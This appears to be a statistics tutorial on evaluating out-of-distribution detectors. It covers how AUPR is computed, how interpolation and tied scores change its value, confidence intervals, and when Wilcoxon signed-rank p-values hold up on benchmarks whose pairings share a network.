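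The size of the ID test set limits how far π* can be lowered towards realistic values. Suppose a detector must catch half of the OOD inputs, with half of its alarms correct. At a π* of 1/1000, it can flag at most about 0.05% of ID inputs, which is four or five images out of 9,000. At 1/100,000, it can flag at most about 0.0005%, which is less than a quarter of an image out of ImageNet-1K's 45,000, so a test set of that size can't show whether a detector meets the target.

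A paper that compares detectors for no particular use can pick a conventional π*, such as 1/2 or 1/6, and apply it to every pairing. Keeping the value constant and stating it matters more than which value is chosen. If the detectors might be used where anomalies are rare, the paper can add AUPR over a range of lower base rates, as Brabec and colleagues suggest, stopping where the result depends on a handful of ID images. Any base rate at which two detectors swap ranks is worth reporting. Publishing the scores, or recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds, lets readers who know their own anomaly rate calculate the precision they would get.

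## How is the area computed, and how precise is one value?

A finite test set gives only separate points on the precision-recall curve, one for each distinct score. The area therefore depends on how a program joins these points and on which examples happened to be in the test set.

### Average precision and the trapezoid rule

Average precision joins the points with steps. Let Rₙ and Pₙ be recall and precision at the nth threshold, counting down from the highest score, with R₀ = 0. The documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the sum as

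average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

The area is the sum of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall that threshold adds. A threshold that adds only negatives contributes nothing, because recall doesn't change. If no scores tie, the sum equals the mean precision at the ranks of the positives. For the ranking O I O I I O I I I I, where O is a positive and I is a negative, it is 0.72.

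The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so it uses the average of Pₙ₋₁ and Pₙ in place of Pₙ. On the same ranking, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall, it gives (1 + 7/12 + 9/20) / 3, or 0.68. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the trapezoid rule can be too optimistic, but here it gives the lower value. Whether it overstates the area depends on how far apart the points are and whether precision falls between them.

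### Why straight lines overstate the area

Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold the detector has 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and at the next it has 10 and 30. Between these thresholds, each additional true positive comes with five more false positives.

| True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
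| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 7.5 | 17.5 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Halfway between the two points, precision is 7.5/25 = 0.30, while the straight line gives 0.375. A user could achieve 0.30 on average by tossing a coin for each input to choose between the two thresholds, but the two points provide no evidence that 0.375 is achievable.

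The counts of true and false positives both change linearly, but precision is the ratio of true positives to all flagged inputs. It drops quickly at first, when the detector has flagged few inputs, and more slowly later. Mean precision over this stretch of the curve is 0.32. The straight line gives 0.375 and the step used in average precision gives 0.25, so average precision is too low when points are far apart.

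Where precision rises between two points, the correct curve runs above the straight line instead. This happens when no scores tie, because an additional negative lowers precision without changing recall, which makes a vertical drop, and an additional positive then raises precision. Straight lines through every point therefore slightly understate the area. On the ten-example ranking, correct interpolation gives 0.683 and the trapezoid rule gives 0.678. But a program that skips the vertical drops and joins the highest precision at each level of recall gives 0.81.

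Linear interpolation can greatly overstate the area when a curve has few points. Davis and Goadrich describe a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the curve has a single known point, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Joining that point to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031.

Such gaps are less common in ordinary test sets. In *Precrec*, which describes their software for drawing these curves, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2016) found only small differences between the two kinds of interpolation on randomly generated data. They still recommend the correct kind because small test sets, severe imbalance and tied scores can all leave neighbouring points far apart.

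### Tied scores

No threshold can separate examples that have the same score, so together they produce one point on the curve. MSP can produce ties because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1. This happens in a ten-class network when the top raw score exceeds the others by about 20.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and 600 of the ID images and 100 of the OOD images have an MSP of exactly 1. Suppose also that the other 400 ID images all rank above the other 900 OOD images. With ID as the positive class, the tied images are at the top of the ranking, where they affect AUPR most.

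| How the program handles the tie | AUPR-In |
|---|---|
| Keeps the order of the input file, ID images first | 0.95 |
| Draws a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall | 0.91 |
| Takes the whole group as one step, as average precision does | 0.87 |
| Keeps the order of the input file, OOD images first | 0.76 |

The value 0.87 is also close to the average over all possible orders of the tied images, so it is the fairest of the four. The straight line adds four points here. It is the trapezoid rule, which the libraries pytorch-ood and detectors use for both AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. Ahmed and Courville chose average precision instead, because interpolation can be misleading.

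Researchers can avoid most of these ties if they rank images by one minus the MSP, computed directly as the sum of the other classes' probabilities. The 32-bit format stores numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, so it preserves small differences between these sums.

Dingwall points out in *Stepping away from linear interpolation* that joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines inflates the area for detectors that produce few distinct scores when positives are rare. In the extreme case, a model gives every input the same score, so it cannot tell any two inputs apart. If 10% of inputs are positive, the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 down to 0.1 is 0.55, while average precision is 0.1.

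### The same scores in different programs

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten programs. They estimate that researchers have used these programs in more than 3,000 published studies. They found four ways of joining points when scores are distinct and four corresponding ways when scores tie. Most of the programs gave the same AUROC values.

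In one test, a classifier had to pick out a type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells. It labelled one cluster of cells positive and all others negative, so it produced only two distinct scores. The ten programs returned six different AUPR values for it, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining the points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. A classifier with two scores is close to a worst case, so the programs should differ much less on a detector with mostly distinct scores.

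The choice of program also changed rankings. Chen and colleagues re-scored the 13 entries in a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, using all 14 methods the programs offered. One team came first under three methods, tenth under four and last under seven. In a contest to predict which genes certain proteins regulate, one of 29 classifiers ranked second with PerfMeas and twenty-fifth with MLeval. PerfMeas orders tied examples by their position in the input file, while MLeval draws straight lines across them.

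Programs also differ in where they start the curve. Some always begin at a precision of 1, even if the top-ranked example is a negative. The *Metrics* documentation for anomalib, an anomaly detection library, has an example with five positives among ten inputs, at ranks 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. Average precision is 0.46, and the documentation gives an AUPR of 0.49. That value matches a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to the first positive, although the two highest-ranked inputs are negatives. Starting the line at 0, the precision after those two inputs, would give 0.39.

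In the example from ood_metrics' *Calculate common OOD detection metrics*, the precision-recall curve starts at a precision of 0. The only positive ranks second of five, so average precision is 1/2, but the reported area is 0.25. Correct interpolation gives 0.31. No detector scores are tied, so the values differ entirely because there are so few positives.

Chen and colleagues advise against drawing straight lines across tied scores and recommend that papers report the program, its version and its method. The version matters for OOD detection too, because the area called AUPR-IN in one version of pytorch-ood is called AUPR-OUT in another.

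### How much the test examples matter

Even with a fixed method, the area varies with the sample of test images, and the number of positives has the largest effect on how much it varies. Suppose a detector ranks one ID example first, then all the OOD examples, then the remaining ID examples. With 20 OOD examples, that one mistake lowers average precision from 1 to 0.87, because it reduces precision at all 20, especially the first few. With 2,000 OOD examples, the same mistake lowers average precision only to 0.996.

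Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, tested four ways of putting a 95% confidence interval around the area. A valid method produces intervals that contain the true area in at least 95% of repeated samples. The simplest one treats the estimated area A as if it were a proportion measured on the n positives:

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n)

For an area of 0.60, it gives these intervals.

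| Positive examples | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

The area is therefore uncertain by about 0.14 either way with the 50 OOD images in each round of Ahmed and Courville's ImageNet tests, and by about 0.01 in a benchmark with thousands of OOD images.

Near the ends of the scale, this interval can include impossible values. With 50 positives and an area of 0.95, it runs from 0.89 to 1.01. The logit interval avoids this by working with ln(A/(1 − A)), whose standard error is 1/√(nA(1 − A)), and converting the ends back. In the same case it runs from 0.84 to 0.99. (Neither formula takes account of the minimum AUPR that the base rate sets.)

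A bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the test set instead of using a formula. The experimenter keeps the detector's scores fixed and draws a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The experimenter computes average precision on 1,000 such sets and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. Boyd and colleagues recommend drawing the positives and negatives separately, which keeps the base rate the same in every set.

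The remaining method was ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, computes an area on each, and builds an interval from the mean and spread of the ten areas. Boyd and colleagues compared all four methods on scores drawn from three pairs of known distributions, so they could calculate the true area. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times, with one positive for every nine negatives.

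Both formulas gave valid intervals, though somewhat wider than necessary. The bootstrap intervals contained the true area less than 95% of the time, and approached 95% only as the test set grew. Cross-validation did worse, with intervals that contained the true area less than 75% of the time in some settings with few positives. In some cases they were still below 95% with 10,000 examples. The main cause is that estimates of the area tend to be biased in small samples, and the bootstrap and cross-validation both rely on samples that are effectively smaller than the full test set.

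These results favour the formulas when positives are scarce, but the interval simulations used only a base rate of 1/10. The formulas also ignore the number of negatives. In the surgical benchmark with about 100,000 OOD frames and 427 ID frames, they would give AUPR-Out an extremely narrow interval, even though every false alarm comes from one of those 427 ID frames. A bootstrap that resamples both classes includes the uncertainty from having few negatives, and it is probably the better choice when the smaller class has hundreds of examples.

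The bootstrap also assumes that test examples are independent. Frames from one operation look alike, so 427 frames from a few operations carry less information than the same number from separate operations. Resampling whole operations instead of single frames gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

### Resampling two detectors together

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two detectors tested on the same images. An OOD image that closely resembles the training data will probably get a low OOD score from both detectors, so a test set with many such images lowers both areas. Much of the error is therefore shared and cancels when one area is subtracted from the other.

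To compare two detectors on the same images, the experimenter draws one list of images in each bootstrap round, computes both areas on that list and records the difference. Suppose each area has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.03² × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.019. Resampling a separate list for each detector would ignore the correlation and give 0.042. A difference of 0.05 is more than 1.96 of the paired standard errors, but well under 1.96 of the unpaired ones.

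The statistical software MedCalc reports a bootstrap interval for the difference between two precision-recall areas. Its *precision recall comparison* counts the difference as significant if the interval excludes zero.

### Test examples, retraining and datasets

A bootstrap over test images shows how much the area would vary if the experimenter collected more images from the same two sources and scored them with the same trained network. It does not measure the variation from retraining the network with a different random seed, which can be far larger. With 10,000 positives, the formula's standard error is at most half a percentage point, whereas Szyc and colleagues found a variation of 13.3 points across seeds for one detector.

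Measuring the effect of retraining requires several networks trained with different seeds. If two detectors both work on the outputs of an existing classifier, the experimenter can run both on each network and compare them network by network, which removes the variation they share. The interval over test images is enough to support a claim about one released model, but to claim that a detector works well on networks of a certain design, the experimenter must also report the variation across seeds.

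The choice of datasets adds a separate uncertainty, because the margin between two detectors varies across dataset pairings. Using more images or seeds will not reduce this uncertainty. Ahmed and Courville hold out different classes in turn for a similar reason, since one fixed choice of unseen classes may happen to favour a method. For a claim about OOD data in general, the sample size is the number of pairings, so comparisons across benchmarks use tests such as Wilcoxon's that take one difference from each pairing.

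## How does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compare two detectors over many pairings?

A detector's AUPR can vary by tens of points from one pairing to the next, while two detectors' scores on the same pairing may differ by only a point or two. The signed-rank test therefore uses only the difference between the two scores on each pairing. The table gives invented AUPR-Out values, in percent, for a baseline and a new detector on eight pairings.

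| Pairing | Baseline | New detector | Difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 35.1 | +4.1 | 7 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 42.8 | +2.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 49.3 | 50.5 | +1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 60.8 | +0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 70.4 | 73.4 | +3.0 | 6 |
| 6 | 80.1 | 79.7 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | 87.9 | 86.1 | −1.8 | 4 |
| 8 | 91.6 | 96.8 | +5.2 | 8 |

The baseline's scores span 60 points, and the new detector leads by 1.8 points on average. Without knowing which scores are paired, a reader could hardly tell the detectors apart. The differences within each pairing show that the new detector scored higher on six pairings and lower on two, and that both losses were fairly small.

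Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for data of this kind.

### From differences to a p-value

The test has four steps:

1. Subtract the baseline's score from the new detector's score on each pairing.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, and separately those of the negative ones.
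4. Take the smaller of the two sums as the test statistic, T.

The new detector's losses have ranks 1 and 4, so the negative sum is 5. The positive sum is 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 31, and T is 5.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. If so, each rank is as likely to have a minus sign as a plus sign, and all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. The negative sum is 5 or less in ten of them. One has no minus signs, five have a minus sign on a single rank from 1 to 5, and four have minus signs on ranks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. The positive sum is 5 or less in another ten patterns. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 20/256, or 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

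If neither detector had an advantage, rank sums at least this uneven would occur about once in 13 such comparisons. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) warn in *Time for a Change* against the common mistake of reading this figure as the probability that the detectors are equally good.

With many pairings, programs usually replace the count of patterns with a normal approximation. For n pairings it is

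z = (T − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

The result is significant at 0.05 if z is below −1.96. For the eight pairings, z is −1.82, which gives a p-value of 0.069 instead of the exact 0.078. Benavoli and colleagues suggest the normal approximation for more than about ten differences, and exact values are easy to compute for fewer.

### Averages, t-tests and counts of wins

Demšar reviewed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003. Some compared average scores or counted wins, and the t-test was almost the only significance test he found for such comparisons.

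Demšar objects to averages because scores on unrelated datasets may not be comparable, and because one extreme result can outweigh all the others. Suppose the new detector had lost by 18 points on pairing 7 instead of 1.8. The baseline would then have the higher average, by 0.25 points, despite losing on six of the eight pairings. The rank sums would still favour the new detector, 27 to 9, but with a p-value of 0.25. Demšar thinks people generally prefer a method that does well on as many problems as possible, but he accepts that an extreme result should sometimes count in full. OOD detection may be such a case. Once a loss is the largest difference, the signed-rank test gives it the same weight whether it is 6 points or 60, but the size matters to a user who might meet that kind of OOD input.

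The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, so it has the same problems as the average. It also requires the differences to be normally distributed, unless there are about 30 or more of them. Comparisons usually involve far fewer datasets, and Demšar notes that normality tests are unlikely to detect non-normal differences in such small samples.

Extreme results can also keep the t-test from detecting a real advantage, because they increase the standard error. On the eight invented differences, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.069. If the new detector had won by 25.2 points on pairing 8 instead of 5.2, the p-value would rise to 0.21, even though the new detector would have done better. The signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.078, because the largest difference would still have rank 8. When its assumptions hold, the t-test is more powerful than the signed-rank test,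 according to course slides from the University of Auckland.

The sign test only counts wins. Six wins out of eight would not be unusual if both detectors were equally likely to win each pairing, and the two-sided p-value is 74/256, or 0.29. The signed-rank test gives 0.078 because it also uses the sizes of the differences, and the losses were small. Demšar calls the sign test weaker but says it has merits. For example, it works even if a difference of five points on one pairing means something quite different from five points on another.

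The signed-rank test needs differences to be somewhat comparable between pairings. Benavoli and colleagues describe this requirement as qualitative, because larger differences count for more, but only through their ranks. AUPR can fail to meet even this weaker requirement when the base rate varies between pairings.

### Zeros and ties

Demšar demonstrates the test on two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. One version fixed the minimum number of examples in a leaf, and the other tuned it. He compared their AUROC on 14 datasets. The tuned version scored higher on ten, lower on two and the same on two.

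Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks. The two zeros would have ranked 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The next two differences, +0.005 and −0.005, each get 3.5. Demšar then splits the ranks of the zeros evenly between the two sums, ignoring one zero if their number is odd. The sums are 93 and 12. For 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at 0.05, so the tuned version is significantly better.

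Other conventions for zeros are in use. The formula in *Time for a Change*, which Demšar co-wrote, adds the ranks of all zeros to the positive sum, which would make the sums 94.5 and 10.5. Many programs drop the zeros and rank the remaining 12 differences, which gives 71.5 and 6.5. The result is significant under all three conventions, but with fewer datasets the choice could affect significance.

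Rounding creates zeros and ties, and the University of Auckland slides advise against it because it lowers the test's power. If we round the eight invented differences to whole points, −0.4 becomes zero, and +2.3 ties in size with −1.8. Dropping the zero removes one of the new detector's two losses, yet the exact p-value rises from 0.078 to 0.094. Researchers should therefore run the test on unrounded scores, and a reader who has only a table of whole percentages should expect a slightly different p-value.

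### Nine pairings from speech recognition

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared MSP with another detector, the abnormality module. They attached a decoder to a classifier, trained the decoder to reconstruct the classifier's input, and then trained the module to tell clean examples from artificially noised ones. In one experiment, the network recognised speech sounds in TIMIT, a set of English recordings. Of the nine OOD datasets, eight were TIMIT recordings with kinds of background noise the module had not seen in training, and the ninth was Chinese speech. All values are percentages or percentage points, with ranks in brackets.

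| OOD data | AUPR-Out: MSP | AUPR-Out: module | Gain in AUPR-Out | Gain in AUPR-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport noise | 73 | 100 | 27 (7) | 23 (6) |
| babble | 91 | 100 | 9 (3) | 5 (1) |
| car noise | 70 | 98 | 28 (8.5) | 29 (9) |
| exhibition noise | 91 | 98 | 7 (2) | 6 (2) |
| restaurant noise | 67 | 95 | 28 (8.5) | 26 (8) |
| subway noise | 74 | 96 | 22 (5) | 19 (5) |
| street noise | 85 | 98 | 13 (4) | 8 (3) |
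| train noise | 77 | 100 | 23 (6) | 18 (4) |
| Chinese speech | 96 | 98 | 2 (1) | 25 (7) |

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not run a signed-rank test on these results, but their published percentages are enough to calculate one. The module has the higher AUPR-Out on all nine pairings, so the rank sums are 45 and 0. Only two of the 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs are this extreme, all plus and all minus, so p = 2/512, or about 0.004. The sign test gives the same value, because the sizes of the differences don't affect the p-value when all the signs are the same. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, since all nine pairings share one network and one ID dataset.

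The last row shows how the choice of positive class can affect the test. Chance on the Chinese speech is 88% for AUPR-Out and 12% for AUPR-In. The module's gain there is the smallest of the nine on AUPR-Out but the third largest on AUPR-In. If the module had lost on this pairing by the same margins and won on the other eight, the p-value would be 4/512, or 0.008, for AUPR-Out and 38/512, or 0.074, for AUPR-In. The same wins and losses would therefore be significant only with OOD as the positive class.

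### How few pairings are enough?

The smallest possible two-sided p-value for n pairings is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs only when one detector wins every pairing. The last column of the table gives the largest T that is significant at 0.05.

| Pairings | Smallest possible p | Largest significant T |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5 |
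| 10 | 0.002 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 25 |

With five pairings, the test cannot reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05, however large the differences are. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the abnormality module on a handwritten-digit classifier with five OOD datasets. It beat MSP on all five, by 1 to 10 points of AUPR-Out, but the exact p-value is 0.0625. Demšar writes that the number of datasets can be as small as five, but five is too few for this test at the usual 0.05 threshold.

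OpenOOD v1.5 is close to this minimum. It pairs CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six OOD datasets each, and ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K with five each. The test therefore cannot show that one detector is significantly better than another on ImageNet-1K alone. On CIFAR-10 alone, a detector has to win on all six pairings, because a single loss by the smallest margin gives a p-value of 4/64, or 0.0625. Using all four ID datasets gives 22 pairings, although many of them share OOD images or a network.

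A one-sided test halves the p-value, so five wins out of five would give 0.031. This is legitimate only if the researchers chose the one-sided test and its direction before seeing the results.

The normal approximation can also make five pairings seem enough for a significant result. For the handwritten digits it gives a p-value of 0.042 unless the program applies a continuity correction, a small adjustment for T moving in steps. The exact two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.0625 with five pairings. Some programs switch to the approximation whenever differences tie, and two of these five differences are tied. A p-value below 0.05 from a two-sided test on five pairings therefore shows that the program used the approximation.

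With more datasets, a detector can lose on several and still be significantly better. Kim and Scott (2011), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, compared anomaly detectors by AUROC on 15 datasets. Both detectors in the table estimate how densely the training data cover each region and flag inputs from sparse regions. The robust one gives less weight to outlying training points, which should help when the training data contain anomalies.

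| Anomalies per 100 normal training points | Rank sum: robust | Rank sum: standard | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 94 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 67 | 53 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 95 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 99 | 21 | 0.03 |

The rank sums shift steadily towards the robust detector as contamination increases, as expected from its design. The p-values alone would not show this, because they are almost the same at 0 and 20 anomalies, even though the standard detector is ahead at 0 and the robust one at 20. A paper should therefore always report which detector is ahead.

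Kim and Scott split most of the datasets into training and test sets in 100 different ways, but they entered only one difference per dataset into the signed-rank test, as Demšar advises.

### Six monitors on 54 pairings

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used the test on a much larger set of results in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Their 54 scenarios combined three ID datasets, nine OOD datasets for each, and two network designs. For each ID dataset, three of the OOD datasets contained new kinds of object, three contained altered test images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained images modified to fool the network. They compared six detectors, which they call monitors, including MSP and one based on Mahalanobis distance, and ran a signed-rank test on every pair.

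Guérin and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor that is good at detecting OOD inputs is also good at detecting the classifier's mistakes, which they consider the real purpose of a monitor. The tasks differ because a classifier can be right about a blurred image and wrong about an ordinary one. They found that the pattern of significant differences between monitors changed with the task. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for mistakes, but not for OOD inputs. They conclude that OOD tests are not a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors.

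The tests used precision and recall at one threshold, not AUPR. A monitor can raise its recall by flagging more inputs, so a significant win on recall does not show that it separates the two classes better. The other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1 score, but Outside-the-Box has no adjustable threshold, so its high recall may partly reflect how many inputs it flags. A test on AUPR would have avoided this problem, but only for monitors that produce a score.

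In another experiment, they changed the training data of Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws a box around the network's internal features for each class and flags any input whose features fall outside the box. They compared boxes drawn around the features of all the training images with boxes drawn around the features of only those the network classified correctly. They measured how well each version detected mistakes and averaged each measure over the 54 scenarios.

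| Training images | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| correctly classified only | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| p-value of signed-rank test | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

Recall rose by only 0.02, while its standard deviation across scenarios was almost 0.2. The p-value is still tiny because the change was consistent. Recall cannot fall in any scenario, because leaving out training images can only shrink a box or leave it unchanged, so the monitor flags everything it flagged before and possibly more. The reported p-value fits this, since a one-sided test with 45 gains, nine zeros and no losses would give about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ by the normal approximation.

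The test on precision is more informative, because precision could have moved either way. Precision was significantly worse with the smaller boxes, although both means round to 0.68. In the scenarios where it fell, the monitor must have discarded more valid predictions, because it still caught at least as many errors. This contradicts the claim by Guérin and colleagues that the monitor catches more errors without discarding additional valid predictions.

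### The rank-sum test

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test is a different test, which compares two separate groups instead of paired values. Hendrycks and Gimpel use it to report that the AUROCs of MSP differ from chance with high significance. The two groups are the scores of the ID and OOD examples from one pairing, so the sample size is the number of examples.

The rank-sum test is closely related to AUROC. In the ten-example ranking O I O I I O I I I I, the OOD examples have ranks 10, 8 and 5 counting up from the lowest score, for a sum of 23. Subtracting 6, the smallest sum three examples can have, leaves 17, the number of correctly ranked pairs in the AUROC of 17/21. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 11 do at least this well, so the two-sided p-value is 22/120, or 0.18. Ten examples are too few to show that this detector is better than chance.

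On a typical benchmark, a test against chance is usually significant even for a poor detector. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, an AUROC of 0.51 differs from chance with a p-value of about 0.01. This shows only that the detector does better than guessing on that pairing. It does not compare the detector with any other, and it concerns AUROC rather than AUPR.

Using the rank-sum test by mistake would discard the pairing. On the eight invented pairings, it would compare each of the new detector's scores with each of the baseline's, including scores from different pairings. The new detector scores higher in 34 of these 64 comparisons, and the p-value is about 0.88, compared with 0.078 for the signed-rank test.

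## When can the test's p-value be trusted on these benchmarks?

The p-value of the signed-rank test comes from counting patterns of signs. According to Benavoli and colleagues, this count is right only if the differences are independent and come from a single symmetric distribution. OOD benchmarks can violate both conditions, as well as the requirement that differences be roughly comparable between pairings.

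### Pairings that share a network

The 54 scenarios of Guérin and colleagues are a smaller sample than they appear, because they involve only six trained networks, two for each ID dataset, with nine OOD datasets per network. A network's ID test images, and the scores a detector gives them, are the same in all nine tests. If a detector gives a few hundred of those images very high OOD scores, its precision falls in all nine tests.

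The OOD data overlap too. For each ID dataset, six of the nine OOD sets are altered copies of the same ID test images. LSUN, a set of scene photographs, appears with all three ID datasets. CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset for two of the networks and an OOD dataset for the other four.

If m results all have correlation ρ with each other, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. This factor is called the design effect. Suppose the nine differences for each network have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and differences from separate networks are independent. The design effect is then 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so the 54 differences give as much information about the average as about 11 independent ones.

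| Correlation within a network | Design effect | Equivalent independent results | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 30 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 21 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 38% |

The last column shows roughly how often a test of the average finds a significant difference between two equally good detectors if it treats the 54 results as independent. The signed-rank test has nearly the same error rates when the differences are normally distributed.

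The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. The real value may be lower, because the test depends on the correlation between differences in the two detectors' scores, not between the scores themselves, and a network on which both detectors do badly need not favour either. The problem could also be worse than the table suggests, because the networks share images. But even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the rate of false positives. At 0.5, the p-value of 0.0016 that Guérin and colleagues report for a change in precision would rise to about 0.16, if their test was two-sided.

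### Treating the network as the unit

The simplest remedy is to average the nine differences for each network and run the signed-rank test on the six averages. Benavoli and colleagues describe the same approach for repeated cross-validation, where researchers average the results on each dataset before testing across datasets. With six averages, the result is significant only if one detector is ahead on every network (p = 0.031). If results from the two networks trained on each ID dataset are also correlated, only three independent averages remain, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.25.

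OpenOOD v1.5 has the same problem. If one detector won on all 22 ID–OOD pairings, the ordinary test would give a p-value of 2/2²², or about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging the results within each of the four ID datasets first would raise the p-value to 2/2⁴, or 0.125. Even those four averages are not fully independent, since ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K and the two share their OOD images. Adding OOD datasets would not help, because a test on these averages needs at least six ID datasets to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

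A cluster permutation test keeps the individual differences and their ranks, but flips all nine signs for a network together rather than separately. Six networks give 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, and the p-value is the share of patterns with rank sums at least as uneven as the observed ones. The smallest possible p-value is again 0.031, but one extreme difference has less influence than it would on a network's average, because the test uses its rank rather than its size.

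Hierarchical models estimate the variation at each level instead of averaging over it. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, each dataset has its own true difference between two classifiers, and cross-validation measures it with some error. These true differences come from a distribution centred on the average difference over datasets in general. The model allows for correlated cross-validation results and for noise that differs between datasets. It also pulls the estimates for individual datasets towards each other, which usually makes them more accurate.

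An OOD benchmark would need extra levels for the network and the ID dataset. Three or four ID datasets provide little information about how much the difference varies between them, so the answer would depend heavily on the researcher's initial assumptions. The model's advantage is that it can show this uncertainty as a wide interval.

### What the test detects when differences are skewed

If two detectors are interchangeable, a difference of +3 points is as likely as one of −3, so the distribution of differences is symmetric around zero. A small p-value is therefore valid evidence that the detectors are not interchangeable, if the differences are independent. It does not show that one detector usually wins or that the median difference is nonzero.

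Suppose a new detector wins 12 of 24 pairings and loses the other 12, and every win is larger than every loss. The losses have ranks 1 to 12, which sum to 78, and the wins have ranks 13 to 24, which sum to 222. The p-value is 0.04, although the detector wins only half the pairings.

Benavoli and colleagues' formula for the test statistic helps explain this. The positive rank sum equals the number of pairs of differences with a positive total, counting each difference paired with itself. The eight invented pairings give 36 pairs of differences, and 31 of these have a positive total, which matches the positive rank sum. The test therefore checks whether the sum of two differences favours the new detector more often than the baseline. In the example with 24 pairings, every win is larger than every loss, so the sum favours the baseline only when both differences are losses.

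This may be a sensible way to compare detectors, since large wins can matter more than small losses. But a paper that uses it should also report how many pairings each detector won. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, on 54 datasets. The differences were clearly skewed, with AODE ahead by an average of 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, a median of only 0.7 and a maximum of 16.9. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. Skewness cannot explain that result, because AODE won on 44 datasets and lost on only eight.

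Benavoli and colleagues don't test for symmetry first, partly because failing to detect skewness does not prove that the differences are symmetric, and partly because an extra test would require a correction for multiple testing. They also describe a Bayesian signed-rank test that does not assume symmetry. It repeatedly gives random weights to the observed differences and calculates how much of the weight falls on pairs that favour each classifier. AODE came out ahead in all 150,000 repetitions. The Bayesian test still treats the datasets as independent, so it does not solve the problem of shared networks.

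### How base rates affect the ranks

AUPR can produce the pattern of large wins and small losses even when the detectors' advantages on different pairings are equally large. Suppose one detector has the ROC curve FPR = TPR⁹ and a better one has FPR = TPR¹⁹, the curve of detector A. The better detector's AUROC is 0.95 rather than 0.90 at any base rate, but its gain in AUPR-Out depends on the base rate of OOD examples.

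| Base rate π | AUPR-Out with FPR = TPR⁹ | AUPR-Out with FPR = TPR¹⁹ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1/2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1/6 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1/100 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Base rates can affect the p-value when each detector wins some pairings. Suppose the new detector has the better curve on 12 pairings where 1% of examples are OOD, and the baseline has the better curve on 12 balanced pairings. Real scores would vary a little around the values in the table.

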